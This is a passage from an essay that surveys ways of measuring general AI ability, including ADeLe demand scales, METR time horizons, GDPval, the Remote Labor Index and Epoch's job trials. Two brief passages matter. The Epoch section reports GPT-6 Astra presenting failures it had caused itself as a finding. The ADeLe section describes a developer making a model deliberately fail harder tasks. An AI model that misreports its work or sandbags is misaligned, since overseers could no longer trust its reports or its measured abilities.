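That remedy works only if the faculties are distinct in AI, and the first evidence is discouraging. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 54 open-weight models on text versions of 13 psychology experiments. Grouping the tasks by mental ability predicted results no better than random groups of the same size. The study did not test the ten faculties themselves or include the leading commercial models. If the finding holds more widely, a low score for "attention" would be of little use in predicting how a model will do on other attention tasks.

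Their study also used an n-back test, in which participants see a series of items and respond when one matches the item a set number of places earlier. Like people, models responded more often to lures, which match an item at the wrong distance, than to control items. But models also gave far more false alarms on ordinary items than people did.

### Whose ability a tool shows

Burnell and colleagues want testers to evaluate the whole system, including its built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose how the parts fit together and results for the model alone would not reflect what customers use. They accept the drawback that a system's measured intelligence then depends on its harness, as it did when GPT-6 Astra played ARC-AGI-3. They compare this to deciding that a person has become more intelligent because someone handed them a calculator.

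Tools can also change what a task measures. If a system can search the internet during a history quiz, the quiz no longer tests its memory, and a system with optimization software could pass the rota test with very little planning of its own. Burnell and colleagues leave such decisions to the designers of each test but insist that people get the same tools. This makes the comparison fairer, but the history quiz would then compare how well people and machines search instead of how well they remember.

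### A developer's own yardstick

Google DeepMind sells some of the systems that its framework would rate. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises this concern about the earlier levels, noting that the framework is public but that choosing the benchmarks, certifying results and revising the scheme remain tied to the laboratory that wrote it. No fixed procedure governs revisions, so the company could change the standard just when a decision depended on it.

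The independent audit in the 2026 protocol partly addresses this problem, and Burnell and colleagues say they are working with academics on the secret tests. An auditor could catch leaked questions or lenient marking. But a developer could still choose faculties and tasks that favour its own products, even unintentionally. A stronger safeguard would be for an outside body to choose the tasks and recruit the human sample, which would also be closer to the cross-organizational effort that Morris and colleagues called for in 2023.

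### Which people set the bar

A system's percentile depends on the people it is compared with. Leaving out adults who did not finish secondary school probably makes a given percentile harder to reach on many tasks. Burnell and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that real-world work uses knowledge and abilities that people usually develop by adulthood and sharpen through formal education.

The median is also a demanding standard when it applies to all ten faculties at once. If people's scores follow a bell curve and every pair of faculties correlates at 0.5, ten people in eleven would fall below the median in at least one faculty. To see why, imagine producing each person's scores by drawing eleven random numbers from the same bell curve and subtracting the last from each of the other ten. The median score is then zero, and all ten scores are above it only if the last number was the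 smallest, which happens one time in eleven. A system could therefore have what Burnell and colleagues call a significant weakness and still be as well-rounded as most people.

For specialized skills, however, a sample of the general public sets a low bar. Few adults in most countries know any Finnish, so a system might translate it better than 99% of the sample but still worse than every professional translator. The 2023 levels avoid this problem by comparing systems only with people who have the skill. Burnell and colleagues accept that no practical sample would capture the full range of human ability, and they would want further scrutiny of even a system that reached the 99th percentile in all ten faculties.

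## Scales that rate what a task demands

Google DeepMind's percentiles depend on which people take the test, and an ordinary benchmark score depends on how hard its questions are. ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels", is meant to avoid both problems by rating what each question demands. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) rated 16,108 questions on 18 scales in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which its success rate falls to one half.

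The paper appeared in *Nature* in 2026. The team includes José Hernández-Orallo, who also helped design the Anytime test. The paper represents general ability as a profile of 18 numbers and sets no level at which a system would count as AGI.

### What the scales cover

Eleven scales cover mental abilities, such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and working out what other people think. Five cover knowledge, from everyday facts to the natural sciences. The last two, atypicality and volume, cover other reasons a question may be hard. Atypicality is how unlikely the question is to have appeared somewhere before, which matters because of contamination. Volume reflects how long a competent person would need. For example, getting ten easy sums right is harder than getting one right, but it takes no more mathematical ability. A separate figure, unguessability, is the chance that a guess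 will be wrong, which is 75% for a question with four options.

Each scale has a rubric that describes the levels from 0 to 5+ and gives three examples of each. To make the scales comparable, Zhou and colleagues aimed for a rule of thumb under which about one person in 10^(l − 1) can answer a question at level l, or one in ten at level 2 and one in ten thousand at level 5.

The rubrics don't always fit this rule. One level 2 example is finding the price of a $50 shirt after a 20% discount, which probably far more than one adult in ten can do. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) describes a way to correct the levels. The method starts from questions with known human success rates, uses a language model to estimate how the whole world's population would do on them, and converts the results into levels.

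Rating 16,108 questions on 18 scales takes 289,944 ratings, too many for people to do by hand, so the team gave the rubrics to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Five of the paper's authors rated a sample of 900 cases, with three of them rating each case, and then settled their larger disagreements in a meeting. The team measured agreement with the index

r = 1 − (variance of the ratings) / (variance of random ratings),

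for which 0.7 is the usual threshold. The authors averaged 0.83 with one another before the meeting. GPT-4o averaged 0.86 with their final ratings, and its lowest figure was 0.75, for knowledge of applied science.

An index of 0.86 still allows a typical gap of about one level, which is large on a six-level scale. The authors also knew what the rubrics were supposed to mean, so people from outside the team might agree less.

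### A model with ability 3

To find a model's ability on one scale, the team plots its success rate at each level of demand and fits an S-shaped logistic curve to the points. It uses only questions on which no other demand is higher, so a failure is probably due to the demand being measured. This left 3,785 questions for knowledge of natural science. For Meta's large model Llama 3.1 405B, the curve crossed 50% success at a demand of 4.3.

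Suppose a model has an ability of 3 in quantitative reasoning. In the simplest version of the curve, its chance of success at demand d is 1/(1 + e^(d − 3)), provided that nothing else about the question causes trouble. The examples come from the rubric:

| Demand | Example | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Finding the price of a $50 shirt after a 20% discount | 73% |
| 3 | Working out when 100 bacteria that double every 30 minutes will reach 10,000 | 50% |
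| 5 | Designing a drug trial that allows for several confounding factors | 12% |

A steeper curve would separate the levels more sharply. If it were twice as steep, the chances would be 88%, 50% and 2%. Either way, a model with an ability of 3 fails half of the questions at level 3.

On a test with 100 questions at each of these three levels, the model would score about 45%. If the designers added 300 more questions at level 5, its score would fall to about 28%, but its ability would still be 3. This stability is the main advantage of an ability rating over an ordinary benchmark score.

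Zhou and colleagues make a stronger claim, that the levels form a ratio scale like metres, on which level 4 demands twice as much as level 2. They take this to mean that doubling the level halves the logarithm of the odds of success. But on the example curve, moving from level 2 to level 4 changes the log-odds from 1 to −1, not to one half. The curve gives a clear meaning to a difference of one level but not to "twice as able".

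### Predicting success on new benchmarks

The team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek, of which OpenAI's o1 was the strongest. For each model, they trained a random forest, a program that combines many decision trees. It used a question's ratings and unguessability to predict whether the model would answer correctly.

They compared this with two alternatives that used the text of the question instead. One was a random forest given the average of the question's word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words. The other was a small Llama model that the team trained further for the purpose.

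The table gives the probability that a predictor assigns a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Random guessing by the predictor would give 0.5. The averages give more weight to stronger models.

| Questions to predict | Demand ratings | Word embeddings | Trained Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Questions from new tasks | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
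| Questions from new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.69 |

On familiar tasks, the ratings did no better than the trained Llama, although the forest took four seconds to train, not counting the rating itself, and the Llama took 300 hours on a graphics processor. On new benchmarks, the ratings did clearly better, and their predicted probabilities were off by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the Llama.

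None of the frameworks described so far has comparable evidence of predictive validity, but this approach is weaker at predicting the strongest models. For o1, the figure fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks, while for GPT-4o it fell only from 0.88 to 0.83. Zhou and colleagues attribute this partly to a shortage of very hard questions, since o1 answered 84% of the battery correctly.

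The random forest also does not use the ability profile. It learns directly from thousands of the model's earlier results, and nobody could work out its predictions from the 18 abilities. The team tried a formula that does use the profile, comparing each ability with the matching demand and combining the results with a generalized mean, the kind of average Fourati uses. Its best version reached 0.76, compared with the forest's 0.84 on familiar tasks, so the profile predicts success fairly well, but not as well as the forest.

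### What good predictions leave open

The ratings clearly contain information about difficulty that carries over to unfamiliar questions, but they may not measure 18 separate abilities. The figure for new benchmarks barely changed, from 0.747 to 0.742, when the team kept only six of the 19 inputs, including unguessability. The forest still reached 0.74 on familiar tasks and 0.64 on new benchmarks when it used only atypicality, volume and unguessability, none of which is a mental ability.

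A rating for "critical thinking" could predict failure because it reflects how hard a question is in general, even if it doesn't measure how much critical thinking the question requires. Another useful baseline would be a single GPT-4o rating of how hard each question is. If that rating predicted success as well as the 18 scales did, there would be little reason to think the scales measure separate demands.

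The predictions also cover only text questions with answers that a program can check. The team left out tasks that need long answers or have several good ones. Predicting a model's results on such questions may therefore be little help in judging whether it can do a week's work in an office.

### What the benchmarks turned out to demand

Bean and colleagues judged benchmarks largely from the papers describing them. Demand ratings let researchers check the questions directly, and Zhou and colleagues used them to look for two faults. A benchmark lacks sensitivity if its questions cover only a narrow range of levels of the ability it is supposed to measure, and it lacks specificity if they also demand other things.

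On these scales, questions from a civil service exam, which researchers use to test logical reasoning, also require considerable knowledge and comprehension. Several tests of reasoning about time, such as TimeQA, make uniformly low demands and may be too easy. Most of the rated benchmarks require no spatial reasoning or understanding of other minds.

In a later note, the ADeLe Team gave 14 of the benchmarks a validity score. The score appears to be the number of abilities that a benchmark both claims to measure and does measure, divided by the number that it either claims to measure or does measure. SciBench, a set of university science problems, scored highest at 40%, or two abilities out of five. Nine benchmarks scored 0%, including the sections from the SAT and the LSAT, the American entrance exams for college and law school.

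A test can score 0% even if its questions require the ability it is meant to measure. LSAT questions require logic, but if they are all about equally hard, they can't show the limit of a model's logical ability. The scores also depend on how the team translated vague claims about the tests into its own scales. For example, the SAT questions are supposed to measure "critical thinking, problem-solving and analytical skills", which could match several scales or only one.

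A model's knowledge depended mostly on its size. Models trained to reason step by step were better at mathematics and logic, as expected, and, more surprisingly, at picking out relevant information and understanding other people's beliefs. The last result rests on only about 300 questions. Within the Llama and DeepSeek families, the largest model was barely more able than the second largest on nearly every scale.

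### The search for a common factor

Zhou and colleagues chose their scales in advance. Other researchers look for abilities in the pattern of many models' scores using factor analysis, the method that led psychologists to CHC theory. In 2023, Burnell, Hernández-Orallo and two colleagues found three factors in the scores of 29 models, which they named reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. A few months later, however, Ilić and Gignac reported a general factor in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), along with a narrower one for knowledge, reading and writing. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, the general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variation in Ilić and Gignac's results.

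Recent studies have found an even stronger general factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor accounts for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) puts the figure at 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks, using a related method, principal component analysis. That is a small sample, and the choice of benchmarks matters. The same paper reports a correlation of only 0.04 between HumanEval, the set of short programming problems, and MMLU-Pro, a hard test of knowledge in many subjects.

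The first principal component of a set of benchmark scores can account for 90% of the variation even without a general ability. Five benchmarks might measure five unrelated skills that all improve as developers build larger models and train them on more text. If this shared growth accounts for 87.5% of the variation in every score, each pair of benchmarks correlates at 0.875, and the first component accounts for (1 + 4 × 0.875)/5 = 90% of the total variation. Among models of the same size and training, however, the scores would not correlate at all.

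In the real data, model size explained 25% of the variation in Ilić and Gignac's general factor, with diminishing returns for the largest models. In the study of 29 models, the comprehension factor correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of size. That leaves much of the variation to other causes, including the training data. Developers train their models on much the same web pages and books, so a model trained on more of them will know more chemistry and more history. Ilić and Gignac ask in their subtitle whether their factor indicates intelligence or "achievement", meaning what someone has learned. Researchers could test this by training models of equal size on different mixtures of text and checking whether the factor still appears.

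The ADeLe Team objects to factor analysis because the population of models keeps changing, which changes the abilities that vary enough to produce a factor. It makes a similar complaint about Epoch AI's combined index, whose scale depends on which models and benchmarks it includes. The team also thinks it is inconsistent to say that models have one to three abilities and that they are very uneven.

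The objection about changing populations is sound, but a general factor and an uneven profile can both be real. Larger models may be better at everything and still fail whenever a question demands more of one ability than they have. A demand profile is more useful than factor analysis for deciding whether to give a model a task, because it describes where that model fails rather than how models differ from one another.

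### GPT-4o as rater, filter, grader and test subject

GPT-4o rated the questions, helped remove bad ones, graded the answers and was one of the 15 models tested, so its weaknesses could affect the results at every stage.

The filtering is the most worrying stage. The team used GPT-4o to flag questions that were subjective, ambiguous or had a wrong answer in the answer key. A researcher checked 50 of the answers flagged as wrong and found that 32% were wrong and 6% were right, but could not tell for the other 62%. The team then dropped the 16% of questions that had GPT-4o's lowest rating on any of the three points. A model that gets a hard question wrong is likely to flag the answer key as wrong, so this step may have removed some of the hardest questions.

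The team also dropped about 12% of the remaining questions because GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet disagreed about whether GPT-4o had answered them correctly. This left GPT-4o with unusually clear results, which may help explain why it was the most predictable model on familiar tasks for all three predictors.

Because GPT-4o produced the ratings, they might describe what is hard for GPT-4o rather than what is hard in general. On new benchmarks, the ratings beat the trained Llama by 0.09 when predicting GPT-4o and by 0.11 when predicting Llama 3.1 405B. This is some reassurance, since the ratings were not especially good at predicting GPT-4o. But all these models learned from similar text, so similar things may be hard for them. Having models from several companies and people outside the team rate the same questions would show how much the profiles depend on the rater.

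Zhou and colleagues also warn that a dishonest developer could use the public rubrics to make a strong model look weak. The developer could make the model fail tasks above a chosen level of demand, which would produce a believable profile.

### Harder questions for newer models

Other researchers have begun to use the scales. *Scales++* (2025) has GPT-4o rate questions on 16 of them to pick small, informative subsets of larger benchmarks. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) extends the approach from what models can do to what they tend to do. This work shows that the rubrics are usable, but it does not replicate the prediction experiment.

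The rubrics, ratings and software are public, so outsiders have most of what they need to repeat the work. A shorter battery of 6,179 questions gave nearly the same profiles at about a third of the cost. The table on the project page, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *ADeLe v1.0*, gives a total of 16,308 questions instead of 16,108 because its subtotal for MMLU-Pro is 200 too high.

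The page shows profiles for the original 15 models, all of which are now old. A useful profile of GPT-6 Astra would need harder questions. Some ability scores in the 2025 results were already above 5, the top level of the rubrics, and there are few or no questions above that level. The curve of a model's success rate in that range depends heavily on an assumption that every model's success falls to zero by level 20. That assumption would largely determine the result for a model that answers nearly everything correctly.

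Zhou and colleagues propose a second rubric that would divide the questions now at 5+ into levels from 5 to 10+. By their rule of thumb, about one person in a billion could answer a question at level 10. Human raters could hardly check such a rating by solving the question themselves, so they would have to rely even more on an AI's judgement.

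## Tests based on real work and the length of tasks

ADeLe predicts answers to questions that a program can check, but most paid work produces something longer, such as a report, a design or working software. Some researchers therefore judge AI by the work it can do. In *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* (2005), the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson proposed replacing the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, with an "employment test". To pass, AI programs would have to be able to do the jobs that people ordinarily do. The test would measure progress by the share of those jobs that machines could do acceptably.

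OpenAI's 2018 charter similarly defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is stricter than Nilsson's test in one respect, because the systems must do better than people rather than just well enough.

### What "most work" includes

The charter doesn't specify how to measure work, and the choice of measure can change whether a system meets the charter's definition. Suppose a country has 60 carers who earn $30,000 a year and 40 analysts who earn $90,000. A system that outperforms every analyst but no carer covers most of the work measured by wages (two thirds), but not by number of workers (40%).

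Economic value also changes for reasons unrelated to intelligence. If software made translation almost free, translation would stop being economically valuable, although it would be as hard as ever. Unpaid work, such as raising a child, isn't counted at all.

Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, defines AGI more narrowly as an AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people can do with a computer. Mollick notes that this leaves out physical work, dealing with other people and most actual jobs, in which using a computer is only one of many tasks. Even by this standard, Mollick rates Claude Fable 5.2 as "almost" AGI, because it falls well behind people in parts of many tasks.

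A definition based on work also leaves out how a system learns. A developer could train a model on every existing occupation, one after another, and pass the charter's test with skill that Chollet would say was bought with training data. The model would struggle when a job changed, as a tax adviser's does with each new tax law. Nilsson argued against building a special program for each job and wanted general systems that people could teach, but his measure counts only the jobs done. An employment test could include learning by giving the system a new employee's manual and measuring how much the system improved in a month.

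Testing whole jobs is difficult, so researchers test tasks taken from them.

### How METR measures a time horizon

The research group METR grades AI by the length of the tasks it can do. A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. METR's tasks come from software engineering and AI research. A review of METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* describes how the original study timed people and tested 12 models. The procedure is as follows:

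1. People try each task, with extra pay for speed or success. They fail if they give up, submit a wrong answer or run out of time after eight hours.
2. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of the task. If three people succeed in one, two and four hours, the length is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, or two hours.
3. The model tries the same tasks with no time limit.
4. METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve to the model's successes and failures.

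The curve gives the chance of success on a task of length t as

p = 1/(1 + e^(−k · log₂(h/t))),

where k is the steepness of the curve and h is the 50% time horizon. When t equals h, the logarithm is zero and p is one half. The 80% horizon is the point at which the same curve passes through 0.8.

A horizon of two hours means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The model itself may finish in ten minutes or take all night.

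By this measure, GPT-2 had a 50% horizon of two seconds in 2019, and OpenAI's o3 had a 50% horizon of nearly two hours in 2025. The horizon doubled roughly every seven months.

### From 14 hours to one

In February 2026, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 14 hours 30 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, the best model it had then tested. The 80% horizon was 1 hour 3 minutes. These two points fix the curve, with k at about 0.37, so we can extend it to stricter requirements:

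| Required success rate | Time horizon | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 14 hours 30 minutes | METR's estimate |
| 80% | 1 hour 3 minutes | METR's estimate |
| 90% | About 14 minutes | Extension of the curve |
| 95% | About 3 minutes | Extension of the curve |
| 99% | About 9 seconds | Extension of the curve |

The last rows depend heavily on the assumed shape of the curve, so the nine-second figure should not be taken literally. But the fall from 14 hours to one hour comes from METR's own estimates, and it matters to anyone deciding what to delegate. A 50% success rate may be enough for a programmer who can quickly check the result and try again if it is wrong, but not for someone who runs a payroll.

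### Why long horizons are uncertain

METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's 50% horizon ran from 6 to 98 hours. The interval is so wide because the model succeeded at most of the tasks, and with so few failures METR can hardly tell at what task length the model's success rate drops below 50%. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) acknowledges that even its enlarged set has relatively few tasks that the newest models can't do.

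A small change in results can then change the horizon a lot. For a model with a curve as steep as Opus 4.6's, raising the success rate on eight-hour tasks from 60% to 65% would raise the 50% horizon from about 17 hours to about 26. The timing procedure also limits people to eight hours, so it can't measure how long longer tasks take.

The choice of statistical method matters more for the same reason. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting a mistake in the curve-fitting lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, with less effect on older models. A 20% cut would reduce a 14.5-hour horizon to 11.6 hours.

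The trend is more stable than the individual estimates. Over the whole period, the 50% horizon doubled about every 196 days with both the original tasks and the enlarged set. But a different set of tasks can give quite different horizons. Estimates from WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, were almost four times as long as METR's, although they also doubled about every five months.

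The human times are another weak point. METR counts only the times of people who succeeded, much as the ARC Prize Foundation does, and people with little reason to hurry make a task look longer than it is. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* shows how much this can matter. It instead defines the horizon as the task length at which the model's success rate crosses that of METR's human testers. For Claude Opus 4.5, the two success curves barely cross, which gives the absurd figure in the title, more than 800,000 years. If well-motivated people could do about twice as well on the longest tasks, the horizon would be only 35.9 minutes. The essay concludes that Claude had roughly caught up with METR's testers, who did not have strong incentives, but not necessarily with good engineers trying their hardest.

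### Office tasks and freelance projects

METR's tasks are mostly about software. Two benchmarks cover other kinds of work and compare the AI's product with a professional's. OpenAI introduced GDPval in 2025. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI released the Remote Labor Index (RLI) the same year. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, compared their designs:

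| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Tasks that experts devised | Projects that freelancers had done for clients |
| Sample | 1,320 tasks in 44 occupations | 240 projects |
| Public part | 220 tasks | 10 projects |
| Typical product | Text or an Office file | Video, audio, 3D model or web design |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Judges | Experts | Experts |

For GDPval, OpenAI started with the nine industries that contribute most to US GDP and chose occupations in which people do much of their work on computers. Experts wrote 30 tasks for each occupation. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment maker must prepare a price quote for a client, using a price list and looking up the relevant health standards. Other experts then compare the AI's quote with a professional's and choose the better one or call it a tie.

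The RLI's projects come from the freelance website Upwork. One client wanted a 3D model of a pair of earbuds and five animations of their features, which took the freelancer 60 hours. A few large projects like this raise the average, but Scale AI puts the median at about 11.5 hours and $200. Judges compare the AI's files with the freelancer's. The main result is the automation rate, the share of projects in which the AI's work is at least as good.

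In February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had the top GDPval score. It won 60% of comparisons with human professionals' work and tied 14%, so its work was at least as good 74% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 had the top RLI score that month, at 4%.

RLI scores have since risen from the first result of 2.5%. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives July scores of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives 16.1% for Fable 5, but 15.8% fits the 240-project sample better, because it equals 38 projects and no whole number of projects gives 16.1%. The standard error is about 2.4 points, so Fable 5's lead is probably real. It is less clear how much of the rise comes from better models, because the new models also ran in a better harness.

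### Why the two scores are so far apart

The gap between 74% and 4% does not come from comparing a strong model with a weak one. Opus 4.6 had beaten a version of GPT-5.2 on another company's adaptation of GDPval, so Brand and Burnham suspected Opus might exceed 74% on the original. The scoring is also similar, since both figures are the share of cases where judges found the AI's work at least as good as a person's.

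The products are very different, though, and language models are much better at text and spreadsheets than at video and 3D models. The language models also lacked some of the professionals' tools. In one RLI harness, they worked on a Linux computer, which can't run Photoshop or the design program Fusion 360, so they used weaker alternatives. In another, a separate model made the videos and often garbled the text in them. Early runs also stopped after an hour. A low RLI score therefore partly reflects limited software and time.

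Projects with several parts are harder to complete than single documents. If a model made an acceptable version of each of the six earbud items 80% of the time, and the results were independent, all six would be acceptable only 26% of the time (0.8⁶). In the first RLI results, 45.6% of the failures involved work below a professional standard and 35.7% involved incomplete work.

Task length alone does not explain the gap. Tasks in APEX-Agents, a benchmark covering banking, consulting and law, take experts about two hours, but Opus 4.6 scored 30%. METR's curve for the same model gives a 74% chance of success on a two-hour software task. For a task of 11.5 hours, the RLI's median, the curve gives 53%, but the actual RLI score was 4%. The benchmarks define success differently, so the comparison is rough, but a time horizon measured on software tasks can't be applied to other work.

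GDPval is good evidence that models can produce many kinds of office document at a professional level when given clear instructions. The RLI is good evidence that this ability did not extend to whole multimedia projects, at least with the tools provided. Neither score estimates how much of the economy AI could automate. Brand and Burnham observe that remote labour extends far beyond what the RLI covers, and that GDPval leaves out many sources of GDP.

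### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI has tested models on its own work. *How close is AI to taking my job?* describes how, in February 2026, one of its researchers tried to get AI to do his job, and the AI failed every task. Epoch then expanded the trial into a regular evaluation. Mantell and Stewart report that in the October round, six models each did 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model had its own workspace, a Google account and about as much background information as a new employee. It had one attempt and no human help.

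Epoch's staff graded the work against a list of requirements, but the share met does not show how much of the job was done because, as Hong and colleagues point out, a model may meet the easy requirements and miss the hard ones. For example, when GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment, it limited the length of other models' answers so tightly that 22% of runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models, so trusting the report would have been worse than having no report.

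In the November round, Hong again found no model that met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, the same as GPT-6 Astra in October, while Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. In analysing a data centre, two Claude models did reach the level Epoch expects of a contractor. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempt, and they had trouble identifying the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

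The finding that no model met the standard on any task is weaker than it sounds because of how Epoch chooses the tasks. Epoch had removed a simple charting task after Fable 5.1 completed it in one try most of the time, and now partly automates that step. If Epoch drops each task once AI can do it, only tasks that AI fails will remain. The share of Epoch's total working hours that AI can take over would be more informative, and it has presumably risen.

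The 17-point gap is more surprising because Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch's combined benchmark index. In a later issue of *The Epoch Brief*, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) give Fable 5.2 a record score of 174 on that index. One likely reason is that benchmarks favour well-defined problems, while Epoch's staff also grade judgement.

With so few tasks, the gap could also be partly luck. Suppose the November round again had 11 tasks, and the difference between the two models had a standard deviation of 20 points across tasks. The standard error of the average difference would be 20/√11, or about six points. Chance alone would then be unlikely to produce a 17-point gap, but another set of Epoch tasks could easily give a gap of 10 or 25 points.

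A different model might come first in other offices. That same month, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on their own benchmark of professional work in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, although they rated it poorly at software engineering. GDPx has 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, law and trading.

### Which work to sample

Kan and colleagues, who have a rival product to promote, think it is a mistake to choose occupations by their share of GDP, as GDPval does. They argue that AI's effects are very uneven and that many tasks can't justify the price of the best models, so a benchmark should concentrate on the fields where those models will matter most. For this reason, they left out government and real estate.

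That is a sensible way to track the commercial value of new models but a poor test for AGI, which requires breadth. A system that excelled in 11 lucrative fields could be useless in the rest. GDPval's occupations come from a defined population, unlike GLUE's tasks, but that population excludes most manual work. The RLI includes only projects whose results judges can see or hear.

Tasks also tend to be better specified than real jobs. In GDPval and the RLI, the instructions and files contain what the worker needs, apart from what a web search can find. The model can't ask the client questions, and the requirements don't change halfway through. In an office, working out what the client wants may be the hardest part of the work. This difference matters less for the RLI, since freelancers often get a self-contained brief.

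AA-Briefcase, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, is deliberately messier. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*, its 91 tasks come from projects lasting several weeks, with thousands of chat messages, emails, meeting transcripts and data files. Fable 5 had the best overall score but met every requirement on only 3% of tasks. On 31 tasks, no model met even half of the requirements. Clutter may not be the only cause of the low scores, since a task with many requirements is hard to complete perfectly even when the files are in order.

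### What the judges compare

Judging finished work is partly a matter of taste. When OpenAI first ran GDPval, two experts judging the same pair of products agreed about 71% of the time. Judges for the RLI are told to think like a reasonable client, but they have no money at stake and may prefer the more attractive file to the more accurate one.

It is also unclear what a perfect score means. If two equally good professionals did the same projects and judges had to choose a winner, each would win half the time. If ties were allowed, each would be rated "at least as good" between 50% and 100% of the time, depending on how often the judges called a tie. On GDPval, GPT-5.2 Pro won 60% of comparisons, tied 14% and lost 26%, so judges preferred its work more than twice as often as the professional's. Its score of 74% does not mean that it was 74% as good as a professional. For the same reason,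 the 15.8% on the RLI should not be compared with an assumed human score of 100%. Hiring a second freelancer for some of the projects would show what score a competent person gets.

Epoch's standard has the opposite problem. It is clear to Epoch's staff, but another organization might accept a chart that Epoch would reject as cluttered.

### Repeating the results

METR publishes the data behind its estimates, so outsiders can refit the curve under different assumptions, as in the essay on Claude's 444-billion-minute horizon. Results on work products are harder for outsiders to reproduce, because 230 of the 240 RLI projects and 1,100 of the 1,320 GDPval tasks are kept private to protect them from contamination. The ten public RLI projects are far too few to estimate an automation rate reliably, since a model with a true rate of 15.8% would fail all ten about 18% of the time.

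Artificial Analysis runs GDPval's public tasks with the same harness for every model and uses Gemini 3 Pro instead of experts to judge the results. This is cheaper and easier to repeat, but the judge only compares models with each other, so the ratings don't show how any model compares with a professional. Adding professionals' work to the comparison would not fully solve this if AI judges share the preference for AI output that Epoch found.

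Web access makes the tests even harder to repeat. More than half of GDPval's tasks require research, and two of the public tasks already depend on web pages with broken links. About 5% of the tasks are set at a time that has since passed. One is to analyze the energy market in the first half of 2025, which is easier for a model that can look up what happened.

Human work and human judgement also take a lot of time. At an average of seven hours each, GDPval's 1,320 tasks represent about 9,200 hours of professional work, or roughly five years for one person. That work is needed only once, but people have to judge the output of every new AI model. With three judges for each project, as in the original study, one RLI result takes 720 judgements, some of long videos or detailed 3D models.

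## How several tests judged GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Astra at a press briefing on 3 September 2026. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, thought the arrival of AGI "might be about this model" and ended with "Welcome to the AGI era". Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left it to users to decide whether Astra qualified. When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman replied, according to 虎嗅网, that the term was no longer tied to OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft and had become more of an idea about the company's mission.

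Three days later Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, posted that "AGI has arrived". He had said much the same on a podcast in March. Revell (2026) reports in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's chips, with 400,000 more on the way. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* points out in its title that Huang was selling GPUs both times.

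The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a sceptic of generative AI, replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* by the consultancy Forrester. Forrester agreed with Huang's conclusion but thought his post sounded like marketing.

The ARC Prize Foundation provided the most striking evidence but was more cautious than either executive. Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 in one harness and 62.7% in the other, and ARC Prize found that it used fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of levels. But *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (吴, 2026) reports that the Foundation said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI. The Foundation's definition of AGI requires a system to learn any skill a human can, and the games cover only a few kinds of skill.

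### The AGI Society's comparison

Brockman and Huang had not named a test, so the AGI Society, an association of AGI researchers, looked for tests that others had proposed. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI*, published on 10 September 2026, assesses Astra against these tests, the oldest of which is Alan Turing's from 1950.

It had direct results for ARC-AGI-3 and for benchmarks in mathematics, computer use, programming and professional work, most of them reported by OpenAI. It relied on evidence from earlier GPT models for the Turing test and the Lovelace Test. It noted that no one had directly evaluated Astra on other proposed dimensions of general intelligence.

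Some of those gaps would be hard to fill. The coffee test, which the society credits to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a machine to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, so no score on text or software tasks can show whether a machine would pass. Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI has no agreed list of tasks to run.

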